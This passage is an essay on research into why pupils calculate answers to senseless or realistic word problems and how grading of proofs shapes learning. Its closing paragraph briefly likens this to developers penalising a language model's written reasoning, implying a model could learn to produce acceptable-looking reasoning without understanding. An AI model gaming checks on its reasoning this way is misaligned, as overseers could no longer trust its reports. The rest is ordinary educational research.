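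The researcher also told the pupils not to leave any question blank. This ruled out one natural response to a question without an answer and probably increased the number of calculations. A teacher who commented on Kaplinsky's post wrote that high-school geometry students laughed at the shepherd problem, but about half answered 25 after being told that they couldn't hand in a blank sheet.

In group interviews after the Berlin test, some pupils said things that showed they had not noticed that the problems made no sense. One from the mathematics lesson had added the numbers because "its math!" and saw what was wrong only when the researcher read the problem aloud. Another said they always checked their work, by which they meant checking the numbers for mistakes. A third defended the answer of 173 songs by saying that every friend could sing one.

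Other pupils noticed that something was wrong with the problem but answered anyway. One in the language lesson added the numbers, knew that the result was wrong and put a question mark beside it. A girl in the mathematics lesson said she had just written an answer because the researcher had called it a maths test and told them to answer everything. Some pupils gave no numerical answer. One in the language lesson started calculating, then reread the problem and crossed out the calculation. A classmate wrote only a question mark, because the problem asked about pears but there were no pears in it.

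A count of arithmetic answers doesn't distinguish pupils who missed the nonsense from those who noticed it but followed instructions. The Grenoble team's extra question helps a little. Of the French pupils who gave an age, 11% of the younger ones and 36% of the older ones expressed doubt about the problem. The true shares were probably higher, since some children may have had doubts they didn't write down.

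### The didactic contract

The didactic contract, Guy Brousseau's term for the unspoken expectations between teacher and pupils, explains why a pupil might see that a problem is absurd and still answer it. Pupils expect the teacher to set problems they can solve with the mathematics they have learned and the information provided. The teacher expects them to use that information and produce an answer. Zan also includes explicit rules in the contract, such as "leave nothing blank." A pupil who accepts these terms will look for a way to calculate the captain's age from the number of sheep, and will blame a ridiculous result on whoever set the problem.

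In the Grenoble study, an adult told a child in the second year of primary school, "You have 10 red pencils in your left pocket" and asked the child's age. The child said 20. When the adult pointed out that the child knew this was wrong, the child blamed the adult for not giving the right numbers. Spiegel and Selter tell nearly the same story about a girl called Julia, who has 10 pencils and 20 crayons and says she is 30. Both stories may well come from one incident.

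If the contract explains the children's answers, changing its terms should change the answers. Spiegel and Selter report that the German third-graders were given the same problems again a few weeks later, with a warning that some could be solved and others couldn't. Noticeably more of them then said that the problems had no answer, though having seen the problems before may also have helped. The warning didn't work on everyone. One child admitted that the answer couldn't really be right, but said that otherwise there would be nothing to calculate.

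Antonin, a teacher in Poitiers, changed the way pupils responded. *Courrier*, her letter to a journal for primary teachers, describes an experiment with her own class of 20 second-year primary pupils just after Easter 1980. She wrote on the board that a class had 12 boys and 15 girls, asked for the teacher's age, and had the children come up and whisper what they thought. Six told her at once that it was impossible or made no sense. One said he knew her age, which was 34, and another asked whether the problem meant her or some other teacher. Six more came up later, looking embarrassed, to say that they couldn't do it or that the age wasn't on the board. Two stayed in their seats and said nothing.

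Only two children replied without hesitation that 12 + 15 = 27. A third got 27 but doubted that it was an age, and a fourth said 212, which Antonin couldn't explain. At most four of the 20 therefore calculated an age, compared with 84% of the younger pupils in the Grenoble follow-up. A week later Antonin gave the pupils a sheet of problems and had them cross out the impossible ones. All but one recognised every impossible problem, though a few also crossed out problems they could have solved.

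Antonin's class wasn't typical, because she had been trying to develop her pupils' critical thinking. She also asked for opinions rather than solutions. Even so, her results suggest that many seven-year-olds can recognise an unanswerable problem if they can say so privately. The six embarrassed children seem to have blamed themselves for not finding an answer. Similarly, when a fourth-grade teacher tried the shepherd problem after reading Kaplinsky's post, two pupils wrote that the question made no sense, felt that they had failed, and were surprised to hear that they were right.

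Marks are one way to enforce the contract, but a teacher can also do it by frowning or moving on to another pupil. Zan quotes the American researcher Paul Cobb, who argued in 1986 that pupils' goals in mathematics lessons are mainly social, and that they try to get some responses from the teacher and avoid others. A child who has learned from these reactions that silence disappoints the teacher might calculate the captain's age even in a school that gave no marks.

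### Whether answering is reasonable

*Every word problem has a solution* (Reusser and Stebler, 1997) describes a "social rationality" in the way pupils solve school problems. Pupils' experience can make these answers rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil has met 1,000 word problems, all of which had answers, and misreads one problem in twenty. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance that the next problem has no answer at 1 in 1,002. A problem that seems senseless is then about fifty times more likely to be misread than unanswerable, so it is sensible for the pupil to look harder for a hidden connection.

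Some children looked for a link between the animals and the shepherd's age. Spiegel and Selter's pupils suggested that he received a sheep or a goat every birthday, or that he kept forgetting his age and bought one animal a year to keep count. In either case, the total number of animals would give his age. These explanations are imaginative, but the children may have invented them after answering, to satisfy an interviewer.

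The defence is weaker for a problem as short as the captain's. A second reading is enough to show that the animals have nothing to do with his age, as it was for the pupil in Berlin who crossed the question out. In the problem about the 27-year-old shepherd, trusting the teacher to have provided the right information would have led directly to the answer.

Critics object that trick questions measure obedience more than understanding. Kaplinsky himself concluded that many of his pupils knew the question was crazy but felt obliged to answer. One pupil worked out 120, then said there wasn't enough information, seemed uncomfortable with that and guessed 90. This pupil is counted among the 75% despite having understood the problem.

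The objection is right about pupils like this one, so the headline figures overstate how many children fail to see the absurdity. But it doesn't fit the pupil in Berlin who understood only after hearing the problem read aloud. A fairer test would let pupils reject a question without defying anyone, as Antonin's worksheet did. An interviewer can also challenge the answer. An interview guide from KIRA, a project at the Technical University of Dortmund, includes a problem about a farmer with 5 sheds of 60 cows each. If a child multiplies to find the farmer's age, the interviewer asks whether the farmer can really be 300 years old. A child who laughs and withdraws the answer was probably following routine, while one who defends it may have a real misunderstanding.

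### Differences between school grades

If schooling produces these answers, young children should give fewer of them. Radatz (1983), in *Untersuchungen zum Lösen eingekleideter Aufgaben*, compared children's attitudes to word problems from kindergarten to sixth grade. According to the Institut für Erforschung und Entwicklung des Mathematikunterrichts, about 10% of the kindergarten children "solved" captain problems, compared with about 70% of third- and fourth-graders. Spiegel and Selter describe what seems to be the same study, with more than 300 children. In their account, kindergarten children and first-graders "solved" about 10% of the problems, second-graders about 30%, and third- and fourth-graders between 54% and 71%. Molina and colleagues, also citing Radatz, put the peak at around third and fourth grade.

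In Grenoble, by contrast, the share fell from 84% in the second and third years of school to 31% in the fourth and fifth. Both results could be right if the habit grows until about third grade and then fades. But the levels don't match well. Far more of the younger French pupils gave an age than German second-graders did, and 75% of Kaplinsky's eighth-graders still gave one. The studies used different problems and instructions, and Kaplinsky's pupils had to answer an adult face to face.

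The rise in the German figures is good evidence that children pick up the habit in their first years at school. It can't show that grading teaches it, because over the same years children also learn to read problems for themselves and add larger numbers, work through hundreds of textbook exercises, and find out what their teachers like to hear. A five-year-old who can't add 26 and 10 can't give the captain's age as 36, whatever that child believes about school. Radatz also compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

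The fall in the French figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that the habit simply builds up with every marked exercise. The older pupils had presumably done more marked work, yet far fewer gave an age. Perhaps they read better or were more confident about criticising a question, and this outweighed any effect of marking. None of these studies compared children of the same age who used the same textbooks but whose schools started giving marks in different years.

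ScienceAlert reported that a 2018 mathematics exam in Shunqing, a district in south-west China, gave fifth-graders the captain's problem with 26 sheep and 10 goats. One pupil answered that the captain must be at least 18, because minors can't legally operate a ship. Another wrote that the animals were irrelevant to his age. A third answered 36, explaining that the captain was a narcissist who had matched the number of animals to his age. These answers had spread on social media, where people probably picked out the amusing ones, so they don't show how many pupils simply added the two numbers.

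The local education department defended the question as a test of critical awareness and independent thinking. An exam like this could weaken the habit of always calculating, since a pupil could earn marks by noticing that a problem has no answer. That depends on the marking, which ScienceAlert didn't describe. The department also said that a good question can have different answers. If examiners took this to mean that any answer deserved credit, a pupil who added 26 and 10 without thinking would have scored as well as one who saw that the captain's age was unknown.

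## Realistic problems answered without regard to reality

In the early 1980s, 13-year-olds taking a national assessment in the United States had to work out how many buses an army needs to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Unlike the question about the captain's age, this one has an answer. The division gives 31 with a remainder of 12, so the army needs a 32nd bus for the last 12 soldiers. In the figures usually quoted, from a 1983 report by Thomas Carpenter and colleagues, about 70% of the pupils divided correctly, but only 23% answered 32. Another 29% wrote "31 remainder 12", and 18% wrote 31.

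Two-thirds of the pupils who did the long division correctly therefore went wrong on a step that only requires knowing that the leftover passengers also need a vehicle. The assessment reports national results, not individual ones, so no pupil could earn a mark by writing "31 remainder 12". If marks influenced that answer, it must have been through a habit formed in earlier exercises, where the teacher wanted only a quotient and a remainder.

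*When a half and a half are not a whole* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) describes a later study in which Silver, Shapiro and Deutsch gave pupils in sixth to eighth grade a single division problem of this kind. Only 43% gave the sensible answer, and a third could write an explanation that fitted the story. The researchers also varied the size of the remainder, but this made no significant difference. It should have mattered if many pupils were always rounding to the nearest whole number, because that rule happens to give the right answer with some remainders and the wrong answer with others.

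### Pairs of problems

About a decade after the American assessment, researchers examined how widely students gave this kind of answer beyond problems with remainders. Brian Greer tested 13- and 14-year-olds in Northern Ireland and published the results in 1993. Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure tested 75 fifth-graders in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and published theirs in 1994.

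De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer explain in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World* that the researchers in both studies paired each realistic problem with a standard problem that looked much like it. In one standard problem, Pete invites 8 boys and 4 girls to his birthday party, and the pupil adds to find the number of guests. In its partner, Carl has 5 friends and Georges has 6, and they invite all of them to a joint party. Adding gives 11, which is right only if the two boys have no friends in common. Pupils who solve the first problem can add, so weak arithmetic can't explain their answers to the second.

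The Flemish test had ten such pairs. These are most of its realistic problems:

| Situation | Obvious calculation | Answer using facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Two boys with 5 and 6 friends invite them all | 11 friends | Fewer, if they share any |
| 450 soldiers travel in buses that hold 36 | 12.5 buses | 13 buses |
| Four grandchildren share 18 balloons equally | 4.5 balloons each | 4 each, with 2 left over |
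| Rope in 1.5-metre pieces has to span 12 metres between two poles | 8 pieces | More than 8, because knots use up rope |
| John's best time for 100 metres is 17 seconds, and he runs 1 kilometre | 170 seconds | Longer, because he will tire |
| Two pupils live 17 km and 8 km from their school | 25 km apart | Anywhere from 9 to 25 km apart |
| Water in a flask is 4 cm deep after 10 seconds and keeps running for 30 | 12 cm | It depends on the flask's shape |
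| Someone mixes a jug of water at 80 degrees with one at 40 | 120 degrees | 60 degrees, if the jugs are equal |

The test also contained the problem about sawing four 2.5-metre planks into 1-metre planks, where direct translation gives 10 and the right answer is 8. The four half-metre offcuts together measure 2 metres, which accounts for the two missing planks. Writing ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number, the calculations are

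⌊4 × 2.5⌋ = 10 and 4 × ⌊2.5⌋ = 8

Both use the same numbers and differ only in when the pupil drops the fraction. No word in the problem indicates which order is right, so looking for keywords doesn't help.

Pupils had one space on the sheet for an answer and another for explanations or difficulties. The researchers counted a response as a realistic reaction if either space showed that the pupil had considered the situation. For the planks problem, they counted an answer of 8, or an answer of 10 with a comment that Steve, the buyer, would have a hard time putting the half-metre pieces together. They didn't count a 10 with no comment. This scoring is more generous than answer-only grading, because a pupil could write the expected wrong number and still get credit for expressing a doubt.

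Even so, only 17% of the Flemish pupils' responses to the realistic problems were realistic, far below their success rate on the matching standard problems. Fitzpatrick gives that rate as 84%, while *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010) describes the rates in both original studies as close to 100%.

The rates behind this average also varied widely between problems. The balloon problem drew realistic reactions from 59% of pupils and the bus problem from 49%. On each of the other eight, the rate was between 0% and 17%, and together those eight must have averaged only about 8%.

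Verschaffel and his co-authors suggest that in a problem with a remainder, pupils need their knowledge of the world only at the end, when they interpret the result. In the joint party problem, they have to think about friendship before choosing a calculation. Fitzpatrick mentions two other possible explanations. Flemish pupils learn to answer word problems in a full sentence, which may make them notice half a balloon, and young children have plenty of experience sharing things out. It may also matter that 12.5 buses and 4.5 balloons look wrong, whereas 10 planks, 8 pieces of rope and 11 friends look fine. A pupil who checked only whether each result was a possible number of things, without picturing the story, would question the first two answers but not the other three.

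### Results in other countries

Researchers have repeated the test in Germany, Switzerland, Hungary, Japan, China and Venezuela, and again in Belgium and Northern Ireland. Some expected their own pupils to do better and were disappointed, according to Verschaffel and colleagues. Japanese pupils gave realistic reactions 15% of the time. Two groups of Chinese pupils reached 21% and 28%, but their test papers included advice to look beyond the obvious calculation. On some problems, more than 90% of pupils calculate as if nothing were unusual, according to the Colorado Department of Education's summary of this research.

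Adults do better, but by less than one might hope. Fitzpatrick reports rates of 30% for undergraduates and 48% for a group of trainee teachers, who took a shorter test.

The results are so similar across countries that one country's way of marking is unlikely to be the cause. The countries do seem to use similar exercises. Verschaffel and colleagues, summarizing textbook studies from several of them, describe early word problems as short, stereotyped stories that contain no irrelevant information and ask for one precise number. Some of these problems even assume things that children know to be false.

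Ambrus, Herendiné Kónya and colleagues (2019), in *A Cross-sectional Analysis of Students' Answers to a Realistic Word Problem*, examined this pattern across school years in about 1,300 Hungarian pupils. In the version for younger pupils, a king's valet earns one gold coin a week and has saved six, and pupils must work out how many days he has served. Six times seven is 42, but he could have served as many as 48 days if his next coin is due tomorrow. The share of pupils who answered 42 rose from 30% in second grade to about 80% in sixth, while the share who gave a realistic answer rose from zero to 3%.

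Older pupils were given a similar problem about saved pocket money. Realistic reactions came from 3% of sixth-graders, 7% of eighth-graders and 9% of tenth-graders, counting those who calculated an answer but expressed some doubt. The small rise may be partly due to selection, since the tenth-graders came from upper secondary schools with higher-achieving pupils.

### What pupils said about their answers

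Researchers can't tell from an answer of "10" whether the pupil thought about sawing, so several interviewed pupils afterwards. In Northern Ireland, Caldwell asked a 13-year-old why she hadn't used what she knew about the real world. She said she knew these things but "would never think to include them in a math problem", because mathematics was about "getting sums right".

A pupil interviewed by Reusser and Stebler in Switzerland had thought about the difficulty but still calculated in the usual way, reasoning that there had to be some solution and no other way worked. Caldwell's pupil, by contrast, doesn't seem to have noticed a difficulty until someone asked. In their review of such interviews, Verschaffel and colleagues found that many pupils admitted to answering automatically, while others said they had deliberately played by the rules of school problems. The review gives no count of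 either group.

The American teacher John Holt recorded a conversation, reprinted in the National Academies' *How Students Learn*, with a boy he considered quite a good student. The boy had to put two-thirds of a pint of lemonade into each of six jugs, and worked out that he needed 18 pints instead of four. When Holt questioned him, he agreed that two-thirds of a pint is less than a pint and that there were six jugs. Holt told him that 18 made no sense, but the boy shrugged and said that was how "the system worked out". He could follow the situation when an adult led him through it, but didn't see what he had agreed to as a reason to change his answer.

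Some pupils notice that a problem can be read in more than one way. Ambrus and colleagues retell a story by the Hungarian mathematics educator Tamás Varga about his nephew's homework. In the problem, somebody tells a joke to five people on Monday, each of them tells six more on Tuesday, and each of those tells seven more on Wednesday. How many will have heard it on Wednesday? The nephew found three answers. He got 210 by counting only the people who heard it that day, 245 by including those who had heard it earlier, and 246 by including the person who started it. He was desperate because the teacher might have yet another answer in mind and make fun of him in front of the class.

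The nephew's excellent situation model made his homework harder. A classmate who just multiplied 5 by 6 by 7 would have had one answer and no reason to worry. The nephew had three answers, and because the answer key had a single number, he had to guess which reading the teacher preferred. A teacher who gave credit for stating an interpretation and following it through could have accepted all three.

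### Answers that make sense at school

Reusser and Stebler made the best-known argument that pupils like these are behaving reasonably. Their 1997 article reports two experiments that repeated and extended the Flemish study. In the first, fourth- and fifth-graders worked on standard problems and a parallel set of problematic ones. In the second, seventh-graders worked on problematic ones under three conditions, which differed in how strongly the researchers signalled that the problems were harder than they looked or might have no solution. In both experiments, most pupils "solved" a substantial part of the unsolvable problems without any realistic reaction.

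Reusser and Stebler see solving word problems at school as partly a social skill, so they don't take this as a failure of reasoning. Pupils learn from the exercises they meet, and from how their classes deal with them, what sort of question to expect and what sort of answer will be accepted. By that standard, the pupil who writes 10 planks has judged the situation correctly, because nobody in the classroom will actually cut the planks. Alan Schoenfeld had similarly argued in 1991 that behaviour which brings praise and avoids conflict is a sensible response to school.

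This argument works only if teachers accept the plain calculation. A study of 332 trainee primary teachers in Flanders, summarised by De Corte and colleagues, offers some evidence that they do. The trainees first solved seven realistic problems and the matching standard problems, and 52% of their answers to the realistic ones were unrealistic. They then marked four ready-made pupil answers to each problem. They marked the unrealistic answer correct in 56% of cases and the realistic answer correct in 47%, and judged the unrealistic answer totally wrong in only 18%.

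Suppose one of these trainees, chosen at random, marks a pupil's work and gives a tick only for answers they judge fully correct. On realistic problems, the plain calculation earns an average of 0.56 ticks per problem, and the realistic answer earns 0.47. On standard problems, both approaches give the same answer. In the earlier comparison of strategies, a shortcut could be the better choice if the effort it saved outweighed the accuracy it lost. Here the shortcut is the better choice even if picturing the situation takes no effort, because the trainees mark its answers fully correct more often. Of all the evidence on realistic problems, this comes closest to showing that grading could favour ignoring reality.

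Bonotto and Wilczewski found the same preference among trainee teachers in Italy. But trainees marking invented answers may mark differently from practising teachers marking their own classes. The trainees had also just solved the same fourteen problems in a row themselves, which may have encouraged them to defend their own answers. De Corte and colleagues accept that the study gives no direct evidence that teachers' beliefs cause pupils' behaviour. Some markers do insist on realistic answers, including the scorers of the American assessment, who accepted only 32 buses.

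The Japanese psychologist Giyoo Hatano argued that the problems in these tests are too trivial for pupils to see why careful modelling would be worth the effort, a view Verschaffel and colleagues quote with approval. If a pupil orders 31 buses on paper, no real passengers are left behind. Hatano suggested either making the solutions matter to people's lives or building a classroom culture that values understanding for its own sake. Only the second suggestion directly concerns what teachers give credit for.

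Reusser and Stebler's own second experiment makes it harder to call the answers rational. If pupils gave plain calculations because they had worked out what the adult wanted, their answers should have changed a great deal when they were told that some problems might have no solution. Most seventh-graders still gave plain calculations on many of the problems. They may not have believed the announcement, or may not have known which problems it applied to, but the result fits an old habit better than a fresh judgement about what would please the researcher. A habit can still be rational in the weaker sense that it served the pupil well over hundreds of exercises, and marks could have produced a habit of this kind.

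### Whether pupils pictured the situation

Pupils might calculate without ever forming a situation model, or they might form one, see the difficulty, and ignore it because a realistic answer earns no marks. Both groups answer "10", but a change in grading would affect them differently. If realistic answers earned marks, pupils who had seen the difficulty might mention it right away, while those who hadn't noticed it would still have nothing to mention.

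If poor reading or missing knowledge prevented pupils from picturing the story, moving the same problem to another lesson shouldn't help. Dewolf, Van Dooren and Verschaffel tested this in 2011 by comparing how children in upper primary school understood and solved a quantitative problem inside and outside mathematics class. Molina and colleagues cite the study as showing that how pupils solve a word problem depends on the setting, including the school subject. Their own comparison of a mathematics class and a language class, using unanswerable problems, also suggested this but was too small to be conclusive. Changing more than the lesson had a much larger effect. Of 20 American sixth-graders, only two answered a bus problem sensibly in an interview, but 16 made a sensible order when they had to book minivans for a party by telephone.

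The telephone result rules out the idea that most of these children didn't understand what happens to leftover passengers. It doesn't show that they had understood this during the interview and kept quiet, because booking a vehicle may have prompted them to imagine the journey for the first time. A difference between lessons doesn't show that marks are the cause either, because a mathematics lesson also differs from other lessons in its textbook, its routines and often its teacher.

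The Hungarian questionnaire better shows what pupils had noticed. After solving the pocket-money problem, pupils rated several statements, including one that the problem contained all the data needed for a definite answer. The 35 pupils who had reacted realistically tended to disagree with it far more than the other 509 did. Most of the 509 had apparently not noticed that data were missing, since they could easily have indicated it in this rating even if they had left it out of their answers. They also found the problem more interesting than the realistic group did, so boredom is an unlikely reason for their non-realistic answers.

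If pupils failed to picture situations because they were weak at reading or mathematics, stronger pupils should give more realistic answers. Fitzpatrick tested this with Canadian sixth-graders and found that general academic abilities didn't predict realistic answers. This counts against a simple lack of ability as the explanation, although when nearly all pupils score close to zero, there is little variation for any ability to predict. Pupils who gave more realistic answers also did better on standard problems, even after Fitzpatrick allowed for their other abilities. Perhaps the same willingness to imagine the story helps with both.

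School marks did relate to realistic thinking in Hungary, where teachers grade from 1 to 5 and 5 is best. The 16 older pupils who gave a fully realistic answer had an average mathematics mark of 4.56, compared with 3.82 for the 487 who showed no realistic thinking. This fits poorly with the idea that marks train pupils out of using their knowledge, since the pupils with the best marks would then have had the most training. Those who answered realistically may have found the calculation so easy that they could also pay attention to the story. However, 16 pupils are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

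Caldwell and Hidalgo also suggested that some pupils may not know the relevant facts. A child who has never sawn wood might not think about offcuts. Csíkos gave the ten Flemish problems to Hungarian 10- and 11-year-olds and found that boys and girls differed significantly only on the planks problem, where 19% of boys and 8% of girls reacted realistically. He suggested that boys had more experience of sawing. But with ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by accident, so this difference may be due to chance.

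Wording also affects adults, who can presumably read well enough for a primary-school problem. In *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions*, 336 trainee teachers in five groups solved versions of one problem that differed in how personally they addressed the reader. This difference affected how many of the trainees reacted realistically.

The evidence suggests that most of these pupils could have pictured the situation but never tried, and that a smaller number pictured it but didn't say what they noticed. Grading might have contributed to both. A pupil who got ticks for years without imagining any planks had no reason to start. These pupils would need more than a reason to speak up, which is all the smaller group needs, because they would first have to discover that picturing the situation shows them something they had missed.

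### Who decides what is realistic

All these percentages depend on researchers counting a plain calculation as a failure, and one can object that this is just another convention. A pupil who answers that 11 friends came to the party might reasonably assume that the problem would mention any shared friends. The valet who has saved six coins has served about six weeks, and in ordinary conversation most people would accept 42 days.

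The standard problems depend on similar assumptions. In Fitzpatrick's example of an ordinary exercise, a farmer fences a garden 8 metres by 8 metres. The expected answer is 32 metres of fence, and pupils know not to ask whether the farmer needs a gate. So they have to ignore the gate in one exercise and remember the knots in another, guided only by their sense of what the author intended. Verschaffel and colleagues openly say that the realistic problems require knowledge of the world "from our point of view" and that the standard ones are unproblematic in their own judgement.

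Even the number of buses needed can depend on where one lives. A reviewer pointed out to Verschaffel and colleagues that an American school worried about lawsuits will order enough buses to give everyone a seat, while people in a country with fewer resources may squeeze in a few more passengers. Three of the American children who phoned for minivans ordered one too few, but explained that the last two passengers could go in a car.

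The scoring can also miss good reasoning. Christoph Selter gave 24 German fourth-graders a problem about 820 football supporters travelling in buses with 40 seats. Seven answered 21 buses, eight answered 20, and six wrote 20½ or gave a remainder. In an interview a week later, a boy called Boris wrote that 20 buses were needed and then added ½. He explained that the ½ meant one more bus, half full, which makes 21. Two other children who had given fractions or remainders gave similar explanations. From their written answers alone, all three seemed to have ignored the fact that half a bus can't be sent. Verschaffel and colleagues reasonably caution that an interviewer can't easily tell whether a child had an interpretation all along or invented it to defend the answer.

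Conventional marking can penalise students for bringing in real-world considerations the examiner didn't expect, as well as for bringing in none. Verschaffel and colleagues cite work by Boaler, who observed that girls were more likely than boys to treat school problems as everyday situations, and by Barry Cooper and his colleagues, who found the same of working-class children. Traditional scoring counted both groups' answers as less appropriate. In *Making sense of realistic word problems*, Cooper and Harries (2005) interviewed 10- and 11-year-olds about a division problem with a remainder, and put "failure" in quotation marks when discussing working-class children's answers.

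The objection is strong for the party and the valet, where the plain answer could well be true. It is much weaker for problems with a definite answer. Under any reasonable assumption about the jugs, mixing water at 80 degrees with water at 40 degrees can't produce water at 120, and nobody can order "31 remainder 12" buses. If disagreement about conventions explained most of the unrealistic answers, pupils should do far better on problems like these than on ones that call for an estimate. But Fitzpatrick reports that people of all ages have found the two kinds equally difficult. The Flemish fifth-graders did comparatively well on the buses and balloons, but at most 17% of them reacted realistically to the planks or the mixed water.

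## Geometry examinations and what graders gave credit for

Most studies of word problems recorded pupils' answers but not how teachers had marked their earlier work. Schoenfeld (1988), in *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, examined both teaching and marking in a tenth-grade geometry class (pupils aged about 15) in upstate New York. Schoenfeld and assistants visited the class at least once a week throughout the 1983–84 school year and videotaped two weeks of lessons near the end. They also occasionally observed eleven other mathematics classes to check that this one was typical.

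The class was a success by the usual standards. The teacher kept order with good humour and spent most lessons having pupils present solutions at the board. The class scored in the top 15% on the Regents examination, which New York State set for everyone taking the course.

### What the examination rewarded

Pupils in the course learned to write proofs, which show why a statement about a figure must be true, and to make constructions, which are exact drawings done with only a compass and a straightedge. A proof can explain why a construction works or help someone find a new one.

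The examination tested proofs and constructions separately. Pupils knew in advance the dozen "required" proofs, one of which would appear and be worth 10 of the 100 marks. One required construction was worth 2 marks. A pupil got full credit for drawing the right arcs with reasonable precision, without having to explain them, but got nothing for a correct method drawn inaccurately.

The lessons followed these rules closely. In the unit on constructions, pupils spent about 90% of class time practising with their instruments. One day the teacher called six pupils to the board to show their homework, then remembered that he had only one board compass and sent five back to their seats. The six took turns drawing very carefully, which took twenty minutes. Schoenfeld points out that they could all have sketched their constructions straight away and discussed why they worked.

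The teacher also gave pupils a trick for telling two constructions apart. Every triangle has one circle that touches its three sides from the inside and another that passes through its three corners. To find the centre of the first, pupils bisect the angles. For the second, they draw perpendicular lines through the midpoints of the sides. The first rule works because any point on an angle's bisector is equally far from the angle's two sides. Instead of giving this short explanation, the teacher told pupils to sketch the bisectors in a lopsided triangle. They would see that the bisectors met at a point that wasn't equally far from the corners, so it had to be the centre of the inside circle.

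Schoenfeld (2024), in *Rethinking mathematics education*, recalls that the textbook introduced constructions about halfway through, but the mathematics department moved them to just before the examination so that pupils wouldn't have time to forget them. The move is strong evidence that the examination shaped the teaching, because teachers just following the book would have left the unit where it was. The later account also mentions two required proofs worth 20 marks in all, twice the figure in the original article.

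### What pupils came to believe

Schoenfeld argued that pupils in such classes learn to treat proof as irrelevant to discovery. Evidence for this comes from earlier interviews with college students who had taken geometry at school. They proved some facts about a circle and then had to construct a circle with those properties. Nearly a third began the construction with a guess that contradicted what they had just proved.

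One of Schoenfeld's best-known problems shows what they were missing. *Deductive and Intuitive Approaches to Solving Geometrical Problems* (Jones, 1998) presents the problem with two crossing lines and a point P on one of them. The solver has to construct a circle that touches both lines and passes through P. A radius meets a tangent at a right angle, so the centre must lie on the perpendicular through P. The centre is also equally far from both lines, so it must lie on the bisector of the angle between them. The centre is therefore where the perpendicular and the bisector meet.

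A solver who ignores them might mark a second point on the other line, as far from the crossing as P is, and use the segment between the two points as the circle's diameter. That segment doesn't meet either line at a right angle, so the circle cuts through both lines, although it looks about right in a rough sketch with a narrow angle.

Guessing can be a reasonable way to start. Jones gave the problem to pairs of recent mathematics graduates working with geometry software. One pair dragged a circle until it seemed to touch both lines, but they wanted to be "absolutely sure", so they went on to find the perpendicular and the bisector. Another pair combined trial and reasoning, and both pairs then worked out a proof. These four graduates show that people can move between drawing and proof when they expect one to help with the other, though four people are too few to show how common this is.

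The college students Schoenfeld interviewed weren't the pupils in the New York class. The interviews show that some people treat proof and construction as separate, and the year of observation shows teaching that could easily have this effect. Schoenfeld's case would be stronger if the same pupils had attempted the pair of problems before and after the course.

Pupils also learned that the form of an answer mattered as much as its content. In all twelve classes, they had to write proofs in two columns, with numbered statements on the left and a numbered reason for each on the right. Schoenfeld gives a proof in four ordinary sentences that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Most mathematicians would accept it, but the teachers and the state examiners took off substantial marks for proofs written that way. In one videotaped lesson, pupils' work at the board took up 37 minutes,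 and the class spent 22 of them on questions of form. Other videotapes show students solving a proof problem in two or three minutes, deciding to "do it properly", and then spending up to fifteen minutes on the layout.

Pupils rarely met a problem that took long to solve. On five typical days, the teacher set 28, 45, 18, 27 and 30 exercises for homework. Pupils had a 54-minute period to answer the 25 questions on the constructions unit test, or a little over two minutes each. The teacher advised pupils to know their constructions "cold so you don't spend a lot of time thinking about them".

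A questionnaire asked pupils in all twelve classes how long a typical homework problem should take someone who understood the material. The average answer was 2.2 minutes. They said they would work on a problem for an average of 11.7 minutes before deciding it was impossible. The 2.2-minute average may just reflect their homework, which did consist of two-minute exercises. The 11.7-minute limit is more worrying, because a pupil who keeps to it will abandon any problem that needs half an hour.

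In another part of the questionnaire, pupils rated statements from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("not at all true"). The statement that school mathematics is mostly facts and procedures to memorise averaged 1.75, one of the strongest agreements among seventy items. But pupils also agreed, with an average of 1.99, that doing a geometry proof improved their understanding of mathematical thinking. Schoenfeld suspected that they were repeating their teachers' views in the second answer, since their own behaviour fitted the first. That may be right, but a pupil who had memorised some proofs and enjoyed working out others could sincerely believe both.

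### The phrase "suspension of sense-making"

The 1988 article compared the geometry pupils with children solving word problems. It discussed 13-year-olds who answered that "31 remainder 12" buses were needed, and pupils who circled the numbers in a problem and then read the problem backwards, because the keyword usually came near the end. A mathematics educator complained to Schoenfeld that the bus question was unfair because such problems weren't in the curriculum. Schoenfeld rejected the complaint, but it supports the article's main point, because if pupils need a special lesson before they can be expected to count the last bus, they aren't using arithmetic to think about buses.

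In all these cases, pupils could carry out a procedure but didn't connect it with what it was about. Schoenfeld named this the suspension of sense-making in 1991. His 1992 review *Learning to think mathematically* describes how it could develop when pupils practise for years on stories that are only a cover for a calculation, and learn to skip the story.

Some later researchers have objected to the word "suspension" because pupils are still making sense of something, namely what the school wants from them. The geometry class fits this objection well, since a pupil who memorised twelve proofs and practised neat arcs had understood what earned marks in the examination.

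### When written steps earn the marks

Examiners in the geometry class did look at pupils' working, which complicates the case against answer-only grading. A proof question already states the conclusion, so the marks have to depend on the steps. Even in constructions, the teacher wanted to see all the arcs so that he could follow the method. Pupils still earned the marks without understanding by memorising the steps.

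The published list made memorising proofs worthwhile. One of the twelve proofs was certain to appear, so each one a pupil memorised was worth an average of 10/12, or about 0.8 marks, and memorising all twelve guaranteed 10. A pupil who understood the proof could earn no more than those 10 marks, and would earn fewer for a clear explanation in the wrong format. Understanding could still help with other examination questions that called for proof skills. The class's good results therefore don't show how much the pupils had understood and how much they had learned by heart.

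Schoenfeld retells an older example from the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who watched a class learn to find the area of a parallelogram by cutting a triangle off one end and moving it to the other to make a rectangle. The pupils could reproduce the argument in correct mathematical form, but they were stuck when Wertheimer drew the parallelogram in an unusual position. Even a careful teacher would have missed this problem when marking their original proofs, because every step was in place.

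Grading written steps is therefore different from rewarding understanding, and the same distinction matters when developers penalise what a language model writes in its reasoning. Written steps are good evidence of understanding when a pupil has had to work them out for a new problem, but poor evidence when the pupil could have copied or memorised them. In the worked example with invented numbers, asking for a sound explanation removed the shortcut's advantage only because pupils using the shortcut couldn't supply one. If they can easily memorise an explanation, the advantage returns.

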